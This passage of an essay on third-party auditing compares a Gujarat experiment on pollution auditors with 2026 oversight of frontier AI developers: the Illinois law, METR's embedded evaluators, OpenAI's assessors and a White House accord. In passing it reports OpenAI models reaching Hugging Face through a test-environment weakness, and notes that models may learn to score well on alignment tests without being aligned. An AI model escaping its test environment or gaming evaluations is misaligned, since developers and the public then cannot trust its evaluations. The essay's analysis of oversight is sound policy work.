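Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. Their sample had 473 plants. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules, and the other 240 went on choosing and paying their auditors. The new rules had several parts:

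- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Engineers went back to a random selection of plants and repeated the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how well the readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old rules, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the plant was emitting. They found about 7% of plants over the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that was actually over the limit. Harvard Business School's *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* reverses the comparison, saying audits are 80% more likely to be falsely favorable when the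 plant picks the auditor. That understates the result, because if the new rules removed four in five false reports, such reports were about five times as common under the old ones.

The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. These plants had the most to lose from an accurate report, because Gujarat's regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

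Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at plants that had not hired them, where they had less to lose by doing so. The false reports under the old system were therefore due partly to the auditors' incentives, not just to dishonest individuals whom a better licensing exam might have screened out.

The experiment can't show which reform made the difference, because the treated plants got all of them. Random assignment might have been enough without the repeat measurements, or the higher fee might have mattered most. The reforms may also depend on one another. Suppose an auditor gains 300 in future fees by pleasing a client with a false report, and loses 1,000 if someone exposes it. Lying is profitable unless the chance of exposure is above 300/1,000, or 30%. If a lottery assigns next year's clients, the auditor gains only the effort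 saved by not measuring properly, say 20, and any chance of exposure above 2% makes lying unprofitable. Rechecks that would achieve little without random assignment could therefore work very well with it.

### What the Illinois law asks an auditor to check

Illinois made audits compulsory for frontier AI developers in July 2026 with SB 315, which OpenAI came to support after backing away from the immunity in SB 3444. SB 315 goes further than California's SB 53, which requires no outside audit, but both laws start from a safety framework that the developer writes for itself. An audit of compliance with such a framework checks whether the developer has kept its own promises.

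The developer in the nerve agent example promised only a test of 200 blunt questions. An auditor could confirm that staff asked all 200, that nobody dropped the embarrassing ones, and that the model refused 196. The developer would pass. The audit would not cover the test the developer neglected, because the developer never promised to run it.

The 737 MAX would have passed such an audit as well, because Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process.

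It is still useful for auditors to check whether a developer followed its own framework. Most disputes over the labs' frameworks are about whether a company ran an evaluation, whether it applied a safeguard, or whether a clarification was really an amendment. Outsiders now have to infer the answers from published documents and the timing of releases, but an auditor could ask for the dated test records. A developer that expects an audit has a reason to run the tests it promised, and also a reason to promise fewer next year. An audit requirement therefore works best alongside a minimum standard that the developer can't rewrite.

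An auditor can judge whether a framework is adequate only if they are allowed to say that its tests were too weak or its acceptable level of risk too high. Financial auditors face this problem less because the companies they audit didn't write the accounting rules. In Gujarat, the regulator set the emissions limit, and auditors only had to measure emissions honestly.

Like other frontier AI laws, Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer comply by meeting an equivalent standard, but it accepts a federal standard only if that standard also requires audits. Without this condition, a developer could avoid the Illinois audit by meeting a federal standard that doesn't require one.

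But the condition controls only what Illinois accepts as a substitute, and a state cannot stop Congress from overriding its law. If a federal statute preempted state rules on frontier AI, as the medical device statute preempts some state claims, the Illinois audit requirement could end with nothing to replace it.

### METR moves into Anthropic

Some companies have let outside evaluators in without waiting for a law. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from the nonprofit METR began work on those terms the following month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six members, with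 company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasized that METR publishes its own conclusions and that Anthropic has no veto over them. Anthropic can, however, require redactions. METR relies mainly on donations and has a policy of not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models.

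Like Boeing's authorized representatives, METR's staff work inside the company they check. But Boeing paid its representatives, and they had the legal power to withhold a finding of compliance. METR's staff have a different employer and can tell the public what they think, but they cannot stop a release.

Two documents METR published on November 5 are early examples of what this access produces. One, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examines Anthropic's assessment of the danger that AI would speed up AI research faster than people could manage. METR read a private version of the report and other unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 15 models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

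Anthropic's private report was more specific than its public one. In the public report, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than the public wording did.

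Anthropic's public sentence was true according to the company's own central estimate, much as TD Bank truthfully told examiners that it monitored Zelle. An auditor who only checked the sentence against the estimate would have approved it. METR did better because it could consider how an ordinary reader would understand the sentence and was free to publish its answer. That answer came late, almost four months after the date of the models in question.

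The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how redaction can limit the evidence readers see from an outside audit. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

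That is a respectable reason for a company worried about the pace of AI, but a company worried about its competitors would give the same one. Readers cannot tell which concern prompted a particular cut. They do at least know that cuts were made, because METR had negotiated the right to disclose them and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

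For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Each company could require redactions or withdraw without any announcement. Beyond what the report notes, none of the four redacted anything important to its conclusions. But the right to withdraw unannounced can bias the assessment, because the company with the worst results is the most likely to use it.

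Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays. It gives these other evaluators less access than it gives METR, and narrower rights to publish. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. So the company has recommended something close to Gujarat's central pool while using the arrangement that pool replaced. One company can't create a pool alone, but the six that signed the same White House accord that September could.

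### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has let independent groups examine early versions of its models before release, and that for GPT-5 it coordinated outside tests of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking, among other things. These groups used their own methods to test particular capabilities of particular models, but they did not review the company's records to see whether it was following its own rules.

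In November 2026 OpenAI announced closer arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in a post called *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The organizations each work within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. METR's policy on payment presumably applies here too. It is less clear who pays the other three groups' costs.

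The agreed scope may matter more than the redactions. An assessor whose finding is redacted may be able to say that it was removed, but a narrow scope prevents the assessor from making the finding at all. For instance, if the scope covers how a model behaves in tests but not the security of the test environment, the assessor could do excellent work and still miss the weakness that let OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face.

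The power to delay a report is smaller, but useful to a company about to release a model. A critical report published a month after the launch can still embarrass the developer, but it comes too late for customers who have already started using the model and for anyone who might have pressed the company to wait.

### An auditor by New Year's Eve

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX joined on September 29, covers more companies but is less demanding. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. A company has internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board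 committee that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found.

This wording is in one respect better than a check of compliance with a framework. The auditor has to assess whether controls are working, so a control that is documented but stops nothing should fail.

The accord creates no legal duty, but President Trump called it morally binding. He said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

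The companies agreed on dates later, on December 3, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By December 31 they are to set up their internal safety teams, hire their outside auditors, and announce how they will put technical controls in place. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

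Oddly, these deadlines let a company hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to test. If the company finishes the standards on the last permitted day, its directors will review compliance with rules that are a few hours old, before the auditor has had time to test anything. At the first review, management will probably only describe its plans.

Under the accord, each company hires and presumably pays its own auditor. The published terms don't settle how much the auditor may see. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and none of the four layers includes making the findings public. Directors, unlike METR, can dismiss a chief executive, but they also answer to shareholders who may prefer an early release. Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to meet the deadline with their existing evaluators. For the other signatories, the accord could bring in an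 outsider where none had comparable access before, and even a confidential audit might find problems worth fixing.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

A federal statute could turn these promises into duties. Anthropic had been circulating a draft of one in Congress when Politico published it on October 16. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that under the bill, evaluators would not need a license, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and some state laws would be overridden.

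Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The argument against strict licensing has some merit, because the field is new and a strict license in 2026 might leave two or three organizations with all the work. But if no one licenses evaluators and developers choose their own, a developer can choose whoever is easiest to satisfy. Ball's proposal and California's SB 813 at least had a public body decide who was fit to certify. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that a license alone would not keep auditors honest, though it might keep out incompetent ones.

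The legal standard for blocking a model limits what an audit could achieve, because the government would have to show that a catastrophe is imminent. If an evaluator reported that a developer had skipped half its promised tests, the finding would be alarming but wouldn't meet that standard. The government would probably lose in court because the skipped tests are the ones that might have produced the evidence it needed.

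Anthropic said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite the wording. The revision matters especially for Illinois because a broad override could displace the SB 315 audit regardless of the law's requirements for a federal substitute.

### How close these come to Gujarat

| Feature of the Gujarat reform | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | White House accord |
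|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company picks the auditor | No | No | No |
| The auditor's income does not come from the company | Yes for METR, no for Accenture | Yes for METR, less clear for the others | No |
| Someone repeats a random sample of the auditor's work | No | No, though assessors might check one another where their scopes overlap | No |
| A regulator sets the limit and receives the result | No, but METR publishes | No, but the assessors publish | No, a board committee receives the report |

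METR's work comes closest to solving the problem, because METR doesn't charge a fee for it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) still concludes that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and holds no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

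The ties are a fair concern, but the third complaint seems the most serious, because auditors in Gujarat changed their reports when their incentives changed. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it does need Anthropic's permission to come back, because it can evaluate little without access to the most advanced models. It could lose that access by being harsh, just as a paid auditor could lose a fee. It has been willing to criticize so far, as in its disagreement over the early-warning threshold. A law that guaranteed access would remove this pressure, which a pool of money would leave in place.

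No one yet repeats the evaluators' work. The natural candidate is the federal testing center in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which could redo a few tests chosen at random. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. A checker that answers to politicians is still better than none if it reruns a test and publishes the score, but it is less reassuring if someone can tell it which scores to publish.

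The last row of the table is the hardest to fill. Gujarat's engineers could expose a false reading by putting a probe in the same chimney and comparing the result with a legal limit. Nobody has set a limit for the risk that a model escapes human control, and experts disagree about how to measure that risk.

### Few auditors, young tests and secrets

This last difficulty is the best argument against relying on audits now. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, makes it in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), writing that companies' claims about loss of control are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. Companies do report scores on tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend), but training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor could therefore confirm that the scores are accurate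 without establishing that the models are aligned.

Cotra proposes that outsiders investigate as scientists do, by forming hypotheses about what might go wrong, looking for evidence, and publishing as much of it as possible. Her example is METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, for which METR published an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code. Publication would let competitors copy safeguards that work and let scientists outside the industry form their own view. It would also show which evaluators do good work, so a company would gain less by choosing a friendly one. Public evidence could therefore provide some of the check on auditors that repeat measurements provided in Gujarat.

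This is persuasive for loss of control, but much useful auditing needs no new science. An auditor can check whether monitoring was on during a test, or whether a safeguard the company described in March was still running in June. An examiner could have found the gap in TD Bank's monitoring by picking five transactions, and an auditor at an AI company could pick five internal uses of a model and ask to see the logs. SB 315 could do real good through such routine checks, even if nobody agrees for years on how to measure deception.

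There are too few auditors. Six METR staff cannot follow everything at a company with thousands of employees, and METR has agreed to work inside OpenAI too. Six companies are supposed to have an auditor each by the end of December. Large consulting firms can supply people quickly, but expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, as Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said in remarks relayed by EconoTimes. The companies caused part of the shortage, because nobody can learn to audit a frontier developer without seeing inside one. The shortage should ease as more companies open up, and steady money from a common pool would help evaluators hire. Until then, a few narrow audits done well would be worth more than many broad ones that mostly collect signatures.

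Companies also have good reason to fear leaks. An evaluator with broad access holds secrets that thieves and rival governments want, and it may guard them less well than the developer does. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that gave paid access to public models and ran up charges. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterward.

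This danger is smaller when evaluators work on the company's own equipment, as METR's team does at Anthropic, because less data needs to leave the company. Companies also tend to overstate what secrecy justifies. It is a reason to keep a weapons test out of a public report, but a regulator could still read the full version in confidence, as bank examiners and the FDA do with other companies' secrets. In the autumn's voluntary arrangements, the company decides what to cut, and no public official is guaranteed to see what it removed.
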